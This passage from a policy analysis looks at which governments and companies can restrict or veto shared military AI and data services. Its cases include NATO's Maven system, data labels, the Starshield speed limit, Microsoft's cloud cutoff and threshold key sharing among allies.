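| Accounts | NATO, which limits access by a user's identity and by the classification of the data. It has not made public who approves each account. |
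| Use in an operation | NATO commanders, once the members have approved the operation |

Palantir's role in running the software is disputed. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the German military's cyber force, said in April 2026 that Palantir's own representatives operate it at NATO, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundeswehr setzt nicht auf Palantir-Software*. Bradley's later statement contradicts this. NATO may have taken over the work between April and the accreditation in June, or Daum and Bradley may mean different things by "operate". For example, officers could be running the searches and building the applications while Palantir engineers maintain the platform.

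It matters most who holds the administrator accounts. An administrator can usually change what everyone else can see, so a Palantir employee with such an account would have much more power than one who only delivers updates. Neither NATO nor Palantir has said publicly who holds these accounts.

NATO's control of the system also doesn't mean that each member controls it. Two US Army officers led Task Force Maven, which had eight people serving more than 10,000 users when David spoke to SIGNAL Media. The officers hold NATO posts and work for SHAPE, and there is no public evidence that they have favoured the United States. But NATO's ownership might do little to reassure an ally in a dispute with Washington if Americans direct the team that writes the data rules.

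David said that the accreditation gave NATO full authorisation to operate the system "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities". The accreditation is a security clearance for software and does not commit any government to a war, but it means that the system needs no further clearance when a crisis begins.

No published rule appears to give a member state a veto over a particular use of NATO's Maven, though a classified rule may exist. Each member can block a NATO operation or insist on limits in the operation plan, but blocking an operation would not take back any target list that other members have already seen. NATO's public accounts mention no later step at which governments approve what Maven does within an operation.

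NATO's general rules on AI don't fill the gap. Gustave's summary of them includes principles of responsible use and a Data and AI Review Board. The principle that comes closest to a veto is "governability", which requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principle covers malfunctions, so it doesn't help an ally that opposes strikes on targets Maven found as its commander intended.

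### A picture marked "not for targeting"

The nearest thing to a national veto inside the system is a label on a piece of data. Under originator control, countries already restrict what NATO does with their intelligence, but the alliance has long relied on people to respect the limits, for instance by not forwarding an email. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told SIGNAL Media that Maven can now enforce such limits in software. His example works like this:

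1. A country supplies an image and marks it "not for targeting".
2. NATO staff add the restriction to the image's metadata, the information about a file that travels with it.
3. The system binds the label to the image cryptographically, so that nobody can quietly remove or swap it.
4. When an officer opens the targeting tools, the software leaves that image out.

Officers can still use the image for other work, so the country has refused only one use of it. Two NATO standards, STANAG 4774 and 4778, cover the format of such labels and how to attach them to files. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that David has said Maven complies with both.

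In the earlier example of the disputed coast, state C's only option was to cut off its feed. With a label, C could keep supplying data for the shipping watch but forbid its use for strikes.

The label would still give C much less than a veto over the strikes. It covers only C's data, so B can attack the same battery if another country's satellite has detected it. Its effect also depends on rules written by NATO staff. And it can't stop an officer who saw the battery on the shipping map in the morning from searching for it with another sensor in the afternoon.

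AI makes this last problem worse because it produces new data from old. Suppose the language model reads a report that C has marked "not for targeting" and adds the battery to its picture of the enemy's forces. If the new entry does not inherit the label, the restriction is lost without anyone breaking a rule. If it does, one restricted report can prevent an entry based mostly on other countries' intelligence from being used for targeting. Lubecke says that protection follows data as it moves between NATO's systems, and Gustave's presentation includes a tool for tracing where data came from. Neither explains what happens to a conclusion drawn from several sources with different labels.

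### Could someone outside NATO switch it off?

European governments worry that Palantir, or Washington through Palantir, could turn Maven off. In October 2026 Louis Mosley, Palantir's executive vice president for the UK and Europe, told Reuters that neither the company nor the US government could shut it down remotely. He was responding to fears renewed by Ukraine's reports of restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service. Exame (2026) notes that this is Palantir's own assurance, not an independent technical finding.

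No independent check of the claim is publicly known. The Security Accreditation Board, which is independent of Palantir, examined the system before clearing it for classified use. But when NATO announced the result, it did not say whether anyone had looked for a way to disable the software from outside.

Mosley's claim is still plausible, because a shutdown command has to reach the servers, and that is difficult if they are in NATO's own building on a closed network. Anthropic made a similar argument about Claude in its dispute with the Pentagon.

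Problems that come with the software itself are harder to rule out. A program may need a licence or security certificate that expires, or an update may contain a change that nobody at NATO notices. NATO controls the installation of updates, but this protects it only if its engineers can examine what they install. NATO could resolve much of this uncertainty by cutting every connection to Palantir, running the system without Palantir's staff, moving the system's clocks forward a year and seeing what stops working.

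Even if the software passed, NATO would still depend on outsiders for several things:

- Updates. NATO can refuse an update, but it cannot make Palantir write one. Without updates the system would keep running, with security flaws that nobody repairs and no connections to new equipment.
- Support. SIGNAL Media's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026) reports that Palantir engineers provide the software while military users build applications on top of it. David expected hundreds of such builders by the end of the year. They could maintain their own applications, but perhaps not the platform.
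- New models. Meta can't take back a copy of Llama that is already on NATO's servers. It can decline to supply the next one.
- Outside data. If a commercial provider or a member state cut off its feed, Maven would show an older picture of that part of the world.

NATO could probably fight for months without a software update, but a map of moving launchers is out of date within hours if its data stops. Mosley's assurance covers the fastest way NATO could lose the software, but not a data cutoff, which would make the software useless soonest.

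### Why Germany and France want something else

Germany uses the results of NATO's Maven but has declined to buy the system for its own forces. The main reason given by Daum, the German military's cyber chief, was access to data. He was interested in what the software could do with German data, but said it was "simply inconceivable at the moment" to let a company's staff into the national database (Reuters, *Germany's military shuns Palantir for now, cyber chief tells Handelsblatt*, 2026). dpa-AFX reports that he also said Palantir did not meet certain other German requirements, but does not list them.

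His position is less contradictory than it looks, because Germany can choose which data to give NATO, accepting that Palantir's staff may be near it, and keep the rest at home. The German military first picked three European suppliers to test: Almato (Stuttgart), Orcrist (Berlin) and ChapsVision (Paris). By September it was considering offers from 30 companies and planned to introduce an alternative to Palantir in 2027, according to *Bundeswehr plant 2027 Einführung von Palantir-Alternative* (2026).

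France has built its own system, Arcadia, and tested it in a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, described it as a response to Maven and asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, SIGNAL Media reports. He objects to dependence in general more than to any particular flaw. France is also giving up Palantir at its domestic intelligence service, according to a newspaper article that led to the Dutch parliamentary questions answered in *Beantwoording Kamervragen Palantir* (van der Burg, 2026).

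The Netherlands has the same worry but has kept the software for now. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026) describes a policy with two tracks. The main one is a European system, whose basic version the ministry expects in mid-2028. Until then Dutch forces will use Palantir under three conditions:

- Only Palantir employees with Dutch nationality and a security clearance may have access to the network.
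- All data stays under Dutch control, in a private cloud inside the country.
- Palantir's staff take no part in operations or exercises and see only metadata, such as catalogues and usage statistics.

These conditions answer much of Daum's objection, if they work as described. They don't cover updates or new versions, which is presumably one reason the ministry still wants to replace the software.

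The case for buying Maven is that it works now and allies already use it. In *Schriftelijke beantwoording vragen commissiedebat materieel van 3 juni 2026*, Derk Boswijk (2026), the Dutch state secretary for defence, told parliament that Palantir's products dominate the market, fit what military users need and help Dutch forces work with NATO, though he is not enthusiastic about depending on the company. David makes the same argument more enthusiastically, and says his team connected 15 systems to NATO's Maven in less than a year.

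Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's military modernisation, has argued more broadly for haste. He told reporters in November 2026 that it was 100 per cent certain that "we will lose the war" if the allies slow everything down (Cotidianul, *Inteligența artificială schimbă regulile războiului*). He was talking about AI in general, and a supporter of Arcadia could fully agree with him.

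The disagreement is mainly about which risk is worse over the next two years or so. Without Maven, allied forces would be slower from the first day of a war. Relying on it does harm only if Palantir or Washington withholds something, but that harm would come at the worst moment. The Dutch policy seems reasonable for a country that thinks a cut-off is unlikely soon but possible later. It looks weaker to anyone who expects a serious quarrel with Washington before 2028.

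Dependence can also take effect more slowly, when the supplier's government changes its policy on how to use AI. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that Europeans assumed American AI weapons would stay within principles the allies shared, and that the second Trump administration has put speed ahead of many of those principles. NATO's Maven would still be under NATO's rules. But the Pentagon is Palantir's biggest military customer for the product, and its wishes will probably shape what the next version can do.

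A European replacement would also raise the question of consent. The Dutch are discussing joint development with Germany, France, Britain and Norway. If the five built one system, each would depend less on Washington but more on the other four. They would still need a rule for a crisis in which only three of them wanted to use it.

### What allies still do not share

Adevărul's *NATO mizează pe inteligența artificială pentru a conecta sistemele de armament* reports that Vandier said on 25 November 2026 that NATO already has the technology but lacks the ability to share classified data on a large scale. Much of the argument over who controls the system assumes the opposite, that it is full of shared data. Allies therefore already limit what Maven can do whenever they withhold data from it, even without a veto over its use.

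Part of the difficulty is where to keep the data. Dylan Browne, the head of NCIA, said that NATO allows commercial cloud services to handle Restricted information, the level of about 80 per cent of its administrative and operational work, but not Secret information. Computertrends' *NATO hledá rychlejší cestu od cloudu k rozhodování* also reports his view that public clouds offer newer models and more computing power, while NATO runs smaller models on its own machines for intelligence and logistics.

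NATO thus uses weaker AI because it keeps its secrets on its own systems. The rule is meant to protect secrecy, but it also protects the alliance's control over the system. If NATO moved Secret work to Microsoft's or Google's data centres to get better models, an American company could cut off NATO's access in minutes, and Mosley's assurance about Palantir's software would be of little use.

NATO's Secret-level data is also still spread across several separate networks. NCIA is merging them into one environment for 32 locations, with final acceptance planned for the end of 2027. The Atlantic Council has proposed shared cloud processing in which each ally keeps ownership of its data, so allies would not have to pool everything in one place.

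Vandier suggested that AI could mask sensitive details so that an ally receives only what it needs for the operation. This might persuade cautious governments to share more, but it could also hide something the recipient needs to know. For example, two masked reports of a launcher may look like independent confirmation when both come from the same satellite photograph.

Countries also lack a common way to judge what their AI produces. Major General Paul Lynch, a British officer who directs NATO's intelligence policy, gave an example in Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*. Two members each train a model on their own satellite images, with their own labels and priorities. They then send the same NATO commander contradictory reports, and the commander has no agreed basis for choosing between them.

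Lynch wants common standards for how countries document their models, how they mark intelligence that AI has helped to produce, and what confidence level a model's output must reach before anyone acts on it. NATO members' 32 national classification systems already complicate ordinary sharing. If every pair of members had to agree separately on how to treat each other's AI reports, they would need 496 agreements (32 × 31 ÷ 2), whereas each country would have to adapt only once to a common standard.

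The gap matters for consent because allies approve an operation based on what they believe is happening. Suppose one country's model classifies vehicles near a border as missile launchers, and another's classifies them as cranes. The first government supports action and the second objects. They disagree about what a photograph shows, although they appear to disagree about going to war. NATO has no agreed procedure for determining which model is right before the deadline.

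## What can a state or supplier stop by withholding data or service?

NATO members that withhold data from Maven, or share it with conditions, rely on *originator control*, the supplier's right to decide who may use its intelligence and for what. Since 2025, governments and companies have openly used the same kind of power, suspending intelligence, satellite images, satellite links and cloud services during wars. Some users replaced what they lost within days, while others are still looking for a substitute.

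### What the originator keeps

Suppose Dutch intelligence tells the Americans that a ship is carrying missile parts. If the Americans want to pass this on to Poland, or use it to plan a raid on the ship, they have to ask the Dutch first. ORCON, the American marking for this rule, covers "extraction" as well as distribution, so an analyst who copies one sentence into a new report also needs permission.

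The Dutch have a formal veto over the use of their report. They can't take the report back, but they can stop sending new ones, so a recipient that uses it without their consent risks losing years of intelligence for the sake of one raid. This threat is weaker in a war that the recipient thinks it must win now.

Any ally can stop sharing intelligence without giving notice or getting majority approval. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, raised the problem of allies withholding intelligence in a letter to the director of national intelligence. They cited the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, who had said publicly that they were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. "Sometimes we don't share things anymore," the military intelligence chief told reporters.

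### After the data has gone in

A shared AI system weakens the originator's position because it combines the originator's data with data from others. Suppose state C's radar locates a missile launcher to within about 50 metres, and state B's satellite locates it to within about 100. If the errors are independent, the usual method weights each reading by one over the square of its error, which gives C's reading 80 per cent of the weight and B's 20 per cent. The combined estimate is accurate to about 45 metres (1/√(1/50² + 1/100²)).

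If C now withdraws its consent, the software can recalculate the position without C's data if it stored both readings and the source of each. B is then back to 100 metres. If the software stored only the combined position, nobody can remove C's contribution. Even complete deletion may come too late, because B may have pointed its satellite at that stretch of coast only after C's radar found something there.

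Training a model on the data is harder to undo. Each of C's images changes the model's weights slightly, and no part of the model corresponds to those images alone. Even if C has every image deleted from the database, the model will still recognise launchers partly because of them. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without C's data, which takes time and computing power and depends on the holder's cooperation. Engineers can reduce the work by training separate parts of a system on separate batches of data and retraining only the part that used C's, but they have to plan for this at the start.

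A government can force a company subject to its laws to delete an AI model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. No comparable body could order an allied defence ministry to delete a targeting model.

In practice, therefore, C can veto only improvements to a trained model. This can still matter because armies repaint, disguise and replace their launchers, and a model gradually gets worse at finding them unless somebody supplies new pictures. If C is the only ally with cameras near that coast, B will notice the loss within months. Withholding pictures would not help C stop a strike planned for next week.

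### Britain and the boat strikes

In the autumn of 2025, Britain stopped sharing some intelligence with the United States. Britain has several territories in the Caribbean and had long told the Americans about suspicious vessels, which the US Coast Guard would then intercept. On 2 September the United States began blowing up boats in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific, that it said were carrying drugs. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reports that Britain stopped because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them.

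The report is based on unnamed sources. A British government spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the government does not comment on intelligence matters (*UK stops sharing some intel with US over drug vessel strikes*, 2025). But Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* (2025) notes that Downing Street did not deny the report. The suspension had begun by early October, more than a month before the news came out on 11 November, according to Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* (2025).

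Most of the strikes came after Britain had stopped helping. According to the Trump administration's announcements, American forces had carried out four by the end of the first week of October. By 21 November they had carried out 21 and killed 83 people, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). Losing British help may have made some strikes harder or less accurate, but the Americans clearly had enough other sources to continue, including their own aircraft and satellites.

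Britain did achieve the narrower aim of keeping its own intelligence out of the strikes, and so avoided some of the legal risk of assisting them. But it also stopped helping the Coast Guard with lawful arrests. Canada tried to avoid this. It kept working with the Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). This request is a verbal version of the "not for targeting" label in NATO's Maven, and Canada has to trust the Americans to keep its coastguard intelligence away from the officers who plan strikes.

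Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, publicly ordered the country's security forces to suspend communications with American agencies until the missile attacks on boats stopped. Britain's silence kept the quarrel small, but it also left Washington with no stated demand it could meet to get the intelligence back.

### Ukraine's week without American pictures

The United States did far more damage in March 2025 by withholding intelligence from Ukraine, because Ukraine depended on it every day. President Trump suspended military aid and intelligence sharing early that month, after a quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office. He restored both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

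The order also covered commercial satellite images. VietNamNet's *Ukraine sắp thua trong cuộc chiến UAV với Nga?* reports that the satellite company Maxar confirmed the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in an American programme that distributes such images, and that the Pentagon's mapping agency stopped passing on images it had bought. Maxar takes the pictures, but Ukraine got them through a programme that Washington paid for, so Washington could close the accounts whether or not Maxar agreed with its reasons.

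Dimko Zhluktenko, who serves in Ukraine's drone forces, said his unit relied more on images from companies like Maxar than on intelligence directly from the US government. It used the images to plan reconnaissance flights, find depots and stored tanks behind the front, and see what a strike had hit. Russian jamming of satellite navigation made the images more important, since pilots had to navigate by comparing the ground with a recent image.

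Other satellite companies and high-flying drones offered substitutes, but VietNamNet doubted that they could replace Maxar's images and American intelligence. The pause ended too soon to show how well Ukraine would have adapted. Ukrainian forces also kept the images they had already downloaded, though an image of a bridge would have stayed useful much longer than one of a column of vehicles.

The Americans withheld something Ukraine needed for almost all its operations because they wanted to change its position on a ceasefire, not because they objected to any particular strike. A practical veto can thus work as general pressure, and a state that depends on an ally for one service may have to give way on an unrelated question.

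### A British missile that needs American data

A state or supplier can also restrict the use of a part or a file long before a crisis, through its licence. Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain and France developed together, flies low, compares the ground beneath it with a stored map, and near the end matches its infrared camera's image with a stored picture of the target. Before take-off, planners have to load the route, map and picture, and they need to know where the enemy's air defences are. Some of the data and software for this comes from the United States, according to British and American press reports.

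Britain helped build the Storm Shadow missile and gave some to Ukraine in 2023, but the United States had to lift limits on their use before Ukraine could fire them at targets inside Russia. Prime Minister Starmer raised the question with President Biden in Washington in September 2024 and left without an answer. Ukraine first fired the missiles into Russia on 20 November, days after Biden had allowed it to use American long-range missiles there.

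The Trump administration tightened the limits again. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Pentagon review gave Defense Secretary Hegseth the final say over long-range strikes into Russia with American missiles, and with Storm Shadow because it relied on American targeting data. In October the newspaper reported that this authority had passed to the general who commands US forces in Europe. Ukraine had just used Storm Shadows against a chemical plant in Bryansk, Russia. Trump called the October report "fake news" and said the United States had nothing to do with those missiles.

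Neither Britain nor the United States has published the rule. If the reports are right, the United States has two possible vetoes, and it isn't clear which matters more. One is the practical effect of withholding data. Without up-to-date American data, the missile can still fly, but it is less accurate and runs into more air defences. Britain and France have their own satellites and planners and could probably replace some of the data, at least for fixed targets.

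A supplier state can also restrict use by law. The American arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, cover software and technical data as well as hardware. A foreign buyer needs written approval from the State Department before it passes a controlled item to another user or puts it to a use that the licence does not mention. Under what exporters call the "see-through rule", one controlled American component can bring a whole foreign weapon under the regulations, because they set no minimum share of American content.

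For a shared AI system, these rules could apply whenever someone opens a new account, because letting a foreign citizen see controlled technical data counts as an export, even inside the United States. A targeting model that an American company has built for military use, or trained on controlled data, could fall under the same rules. European states sharing such a model might then need American consent to admit another state, or to use the model in a war that the licence did not cover. American control depends more on who can read the data than on where the server is. Since 2020, storing unclassified data abroad has not counted as an export if it is strongly encrypted from sender to recipient, except in a few countries such as Russia and China.

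Ukraine got around both vetoes by building its own long-range drones and missiles. But it still relied on an American satellite network to help them find their targets and, in many cases, stay in contact with their operators.

### Who slowed down Starshield?

Starshield is the military version of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. It uses Starlink's satellites with a more secure signal. Ukraine gets it through the Pentagon, which by December 2024 had two contracts covering 3,000 terminals there, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine’s Access to Starshield* (2024).

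On the night of 13–14 October 2026, terminals in Ukraine began to lose their connection whenever they moved faster than about 161 kilometres (100 miles) an hour. TechRadar's *Ukraine launches even more Starlink drones despite a 100mph limit* (2026) reports that nobody had warned the Ukrainians. Full service returned on 24 October, when the defence ministry said terminals were working at more than 400 kilometres an hour, according to Mediafax's *Zelenski acuză noi restricții americane asupra Starshield* (2026). On 12 November Zelensky announced that the limit had returned along the whole front. Two Ukrainian military sources told the Kyiv Independent that by the end of the month it applied only over Russian-occupied territory (*Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*).

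A speed limit stops only some uses of the network. Soldiers using terminals on the ground hardly noticed it, and neither did pilots of small short-range drones, which use ordinary radio. It affected two kinds of aircraft that need a satellite link while moving fast: strike drones that fly 50 to 200 kilometres behind the front, and interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Stefan Korshak of the Kyiv Post, whom TechRadar cites, wrote that the limit had shut down the campaign against Russian supply lines "effectively at the flip of a switch". His Ukrainian sources said the campaign had previously cut fuel deliveries by road by 60 per cent.

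The effect on air defence is less certain. Zelensky said in November that Russian drones had got through because the interceptors could not fly fast enough. But the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, found only a small change during the October restrictions. Ukraine's interception rate against jet-powered drones fell from 77 to about 74 per cent, according to Карп’як, in *ISW проаналізував, як змінився показник ЗСУ з перехоплення реактивних дронів*. This means 26 of every 100 such drones got through instead of 23, an increase of about 13 per cent. The period was only ten days, and the weather or Russia's choice of targets could explain a change of that size. Interceptor crews could also return to older radio links, while the strike drones had no comparable fallback over a distance of 100 kilometres.

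Officials gave incompatible accounts of who was responsible:

- Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits.
- Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. The Straits Times, in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, also quotes a senior American official who denied that "the president" had made any such request. The White House did not respond when asked whether somebody else there might have.
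- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order himself. Reuters could not verify this, according to The Korea Times' *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine's military, WSJ reports* (2026), but CBS News, in *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, heard much the same from its own sources.
- Hegseth said that the Pentagon had given no directive and referred to terms of service that users must follow.
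- Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the White House was involved and said that decisions about Starlink's speed and access were Musk's. According to Zelensky, Rubio told him privately that Starshield was more under the government's control than SpaceX's.
- SpaceX blamed a technical issue and said that it had imposed no restrictions.

SpaceX's explanation is the least convincing. The limit was a round number in the units Americans use, it disappeared and came back, and it ended up following the front line, so somebody almost certainly chose it. The Reuters and Wall Street Journal accounts could both be true if an official asked for the slowdown and Musk ordered it. UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026), a summary of the Journal's report, says that one source described a call between Musk and Trump before the restrictions began, but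 that other officials insisted Musk had acted alone.

Musk had already written in March, before he had any reason to avoid blame for October, that Starshield was "not under SpaceX control" (TWZ, *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence*, 2026). If that was accurate, someone in the government must have made or approved the change. If SpaceX could make it alone, the Pentagon has been paying for a military system that a contractor can restrict in wartime. The contract terms that would help settle this are not public.

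IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026) reports that James Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, argued that SpaceX had no right to change a service under government contract just because the signal runs over its commercial satellites. He warned that his committee could not fund systems "that the government will not fully control", according to the Kyiv Independent's *Incoming Democratic chairman warns US lawmakers could halt SpaceX funding* (2026). Ukraine lacks Congress's power to put pressure on SpaceX through government funding, and it did not know whom to persuade. Its diplomats called the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon in the first two days of the slowdown, and a senior Ukrainian official said they were told that the White House had made the decision. By November the Pentagon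 was denying that there was any limit, which Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington publicly contradicted, according to UA.News' *For the seventh day in a row, the Pentagon and SpaceX have*.

At the time, Trump was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, and he blamed the attacks for high energy prices before the November elections. The Straits Times reports that American officials also threatened to stop sending Ukraine warnings of Russian missile launches. There is no public evidence that anyone ordered the speed limit to stop the refinery attacks. But the threat to withhold missile warnings would have used a defensive service to stop an offensive campaign, much as the suspension in March 2025 had put pressure on Ukraine over a ceasefire.

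Ukraine has found partial substitutes. In November its forces used satellite links from the Israeli company HiSKY to attack a bridge between Russia and Crimea, but HiSKY's equipment needs specialist operators. One Ukrainian manufacturer unveiled a strike drone with a top speed of 140 kilometres an hour, just below the limit. On 22 October the defence ministry signed a letter of intent with the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia to explore a system of Ukraine's own. Ukraine's current agreement on Starshield expires in mid-2027, and the EU does not expect its secure satellite network until 2029.

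### When the supplier is a company

Musk had refused an earlier request from Ukraine, in September 2022, for Starlink coverage so that it could attack Russian warships at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. He feared that Russia would respond with a nuclear attack. His refusal in effect vetoed the operation, though he held no public office. At the time he was donating the terminals and had no military contract, according to Fortune (2023).

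The Pentagon contract that followed did not end Musk's influence. Fortune (2026) reports that he still barred the use of Starlink inside Russia in the summer of 2026, when Zelensky asked Trump to help change this. Trump made no commitment. Three sources told the Kyiv Independent that Musk was still opposed (*Musk opposes allowing Ukraine to use Starlink for strikes on Russia*, 2026). Ukraine therefore needed both Trump and Musk to agree, and could not tell which of them would have to agree first.

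Microsoft used the same kind of power against a military customer in 2025, with much less effect. On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Most of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

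Smith said the review had supported parts of the Guardian's report. Microsoft had examined its own business records, such as accounts and emails, but not the customer's files. A cloud company can see how much storage a customer uses and which services it pays for, but if it respects the customer's privacy, it may not know what the customer uses them for until a newspaper reports it.

Microsoft acted too late to affect the recordings. It could have disabled the accounts in minutes, but it took seven weeks to decide. According to the Guardian's sources, Unit 8200 had moved the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft continued to provide the Israeli military with other services, including cybersecurity.

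Anthropic's veto over the Pentagon was even weaker, because it existed only in the contract and Anthropic itself said it could not enforce it once the Pentagon had the model. There is no public account of the terms preventing an operation, and Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer.

The three companies differ in what they keep supplying. A satellite link has to work every second, and Ukraine had no other network as good, so whoever controlled the settings could stop a drone in flight. Microsoft also supplied a continuous service, but its customer could copy the files and rent space from another provider. Anthropic had already delivered a working model to the Pentagon, which had a copy that ran on its own machines. Palantir's assurance that nobody can switch off NATO's Maven from outside depends on NATO also having a copy that runs on its own machines, rather than relying on a supplier's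 continuous service as Ukraine did.

Governments can also pressure domestic companies far more easily than foreign ones. The Pentagon could blacklist Anthropic, and Congress can threaten SpaceX's funding. An ally that rents an American model can do neither, and could only ask the US government to act on its behalf.

### Three kinds of power over one data centre

The Microsoft case involved a Dutch data centre, an American company and an Israeli customer. The first three rows of the table each describe a different power over the data, and each holder could use its power without the others' permission. The customer also had power over the data, but only while its account worked.

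| Who | What they could do | What they did, as far as is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| The Netherlands, where the data centre stands | Search or seize the servers under Dutch law, order Microsoft to preserve the data, or cut the power | Nothing that stopped the unit |
| The United States, whose law binds Microsoft | Demand data from the company, or forbid it to serve a customer | Nothing |
| Microsoft, the operator | Disable accounts and services | Disabled some of them on 25 September |
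| Unit 8200, the customer | Copy its data and leave | Reportedly left in early August |

The Dutch government would have had trouble intervening even if it had wanted to. A cloud data centre serves thousands of customers, so cutting its electricity would have hurt hospitals and shops as well as one foreign military unit. That would have been as blunt a measure as the host's switch in the earlier example of state A. To carry out a search, Dutch officials would have needed a legal ground and a suspect file, and they presumably could not have found the file without Microsoft's help.

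The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a company subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data it controls in response to a valid order, even if it stores the data abroad. In June 2025 the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft executive in France, whether he could guarantee that French public data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened. Encryption helps if the customer alone holds the keys, because Microsoft can then hand over only unreadable files. But a model can only work on readable data, so encrypted storage protects an archive much better than a running AI system.

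Washington can also stop a service through sanctions. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never suspended its services to the court as a whole, which does not contradict the report about one account. The Netherlands hosts and supports the court, but the Dutch government had no power over an American sanctions order. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

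A *data embassy* changes the first of these powers. In 2017 Estonia, which runs most of its government online and fears a Russian attack, signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important databases in a Luxembourg data centre. Luxembourg promised to treat the premises as inviolable, somewhat like a foreign embassy, so its police and courts may not search or seize Estonia's servers. The two countries needed a special agreement because the international rules on diplomatic missions were not written for a data centre with no diplomats. Monaco has since made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

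Under such an agreement, the host gives up its legal power over the data, but Luxembourg could still physically cut off the electricity to Estonia's equipment, though this would break its promise. The agreement also doesn't change the laws that bind the supplier. Estonia largely solves this problem by owning its equipment and controlling access to it. If it rented the same room from an American cloud company, Luxembourg's police would have to stay out, but an American court could still send the company an order.

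NATO already has part of this protection. A 1952 protocol makes the archives of its military headquarters inviolable, so Belgium could not lawfully seize files from SHAPE to stop an operation it opposed.

Whether a host should sign a data embassy agreement for a shared AI system depends on how much control it would give up to get other states' data. State C would be more willing to store its radar data in state A if A's courts had no power over it. But A would give up a formal veto over what happens on its own soil, and if state B then used the system for a war that A opposed, A could stop it only by breaking a treaty. A could keep some control by limiting the immunity to stored data and writing a separate rule for the system's use in combat. Spain did something similar when it let American forces into its bases but required its permission for wars beyond the agreement.

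## Can the consent of several governments be built into the machine?

Even if state A kept a separate rule for combat in its data embassy agreement, state B could break that rule. Engineers have proposed a stronger arrangement, in which the system stays locked until an agreed number of governments approve its use. This would work like the two keys for the Thor missile, except that people can copy software and one of the parties controls the data centre. The mathematics of sharing a key is sound, and companies already rely on it, but nobody is publicly known to have built AI processors that would enforce a shared key against the state that holds the processors.

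### Sharing a key among three governments

A threshold scheme splits a secret number into shares so that any *k* of the *n* shareholders can recover it, while a smaller group learns nothing. In a 2-of-3 example small enough to work out by hand, the secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and takes the line 7 + 3x. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Each government's share is one point on the line.

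| Government | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two governments can find the secret, because two points determine a line. For example, A and C can combine their points, which have values of 10 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 3. The change over these two steps is −5, or 6 modulo 11, so the value increases by 3 per step. The secret is the value at x = 0, one step back from A's point, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

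B's share alone does not narrow down the secret. It shows that the line passes through 2 at x = 2, but a slope of 1 would make the secret 0, a slope of 2 would make it 9, and every other number from 0 to 10 is equally possible. Real schemes use the same method with much larger numbers, often about 77 digits long. A scheme that requires three governments instead of two uses a parabola instead of a line, because a parabola takes three points to determine.

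Allies could encrypt a model's weights and share the key in this way. But once they approve the first use, somebody has to assemble the key to unlock the weights, and anyone who has seen it can use it again without further approval.

*Threshold signatures* avoid this problem. A digital signature is a number that software calculates from a message and a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In a threshold scheme, each government uses its share of the private key to calculate part of the signature, and any *k* parts combine into a valid signature.

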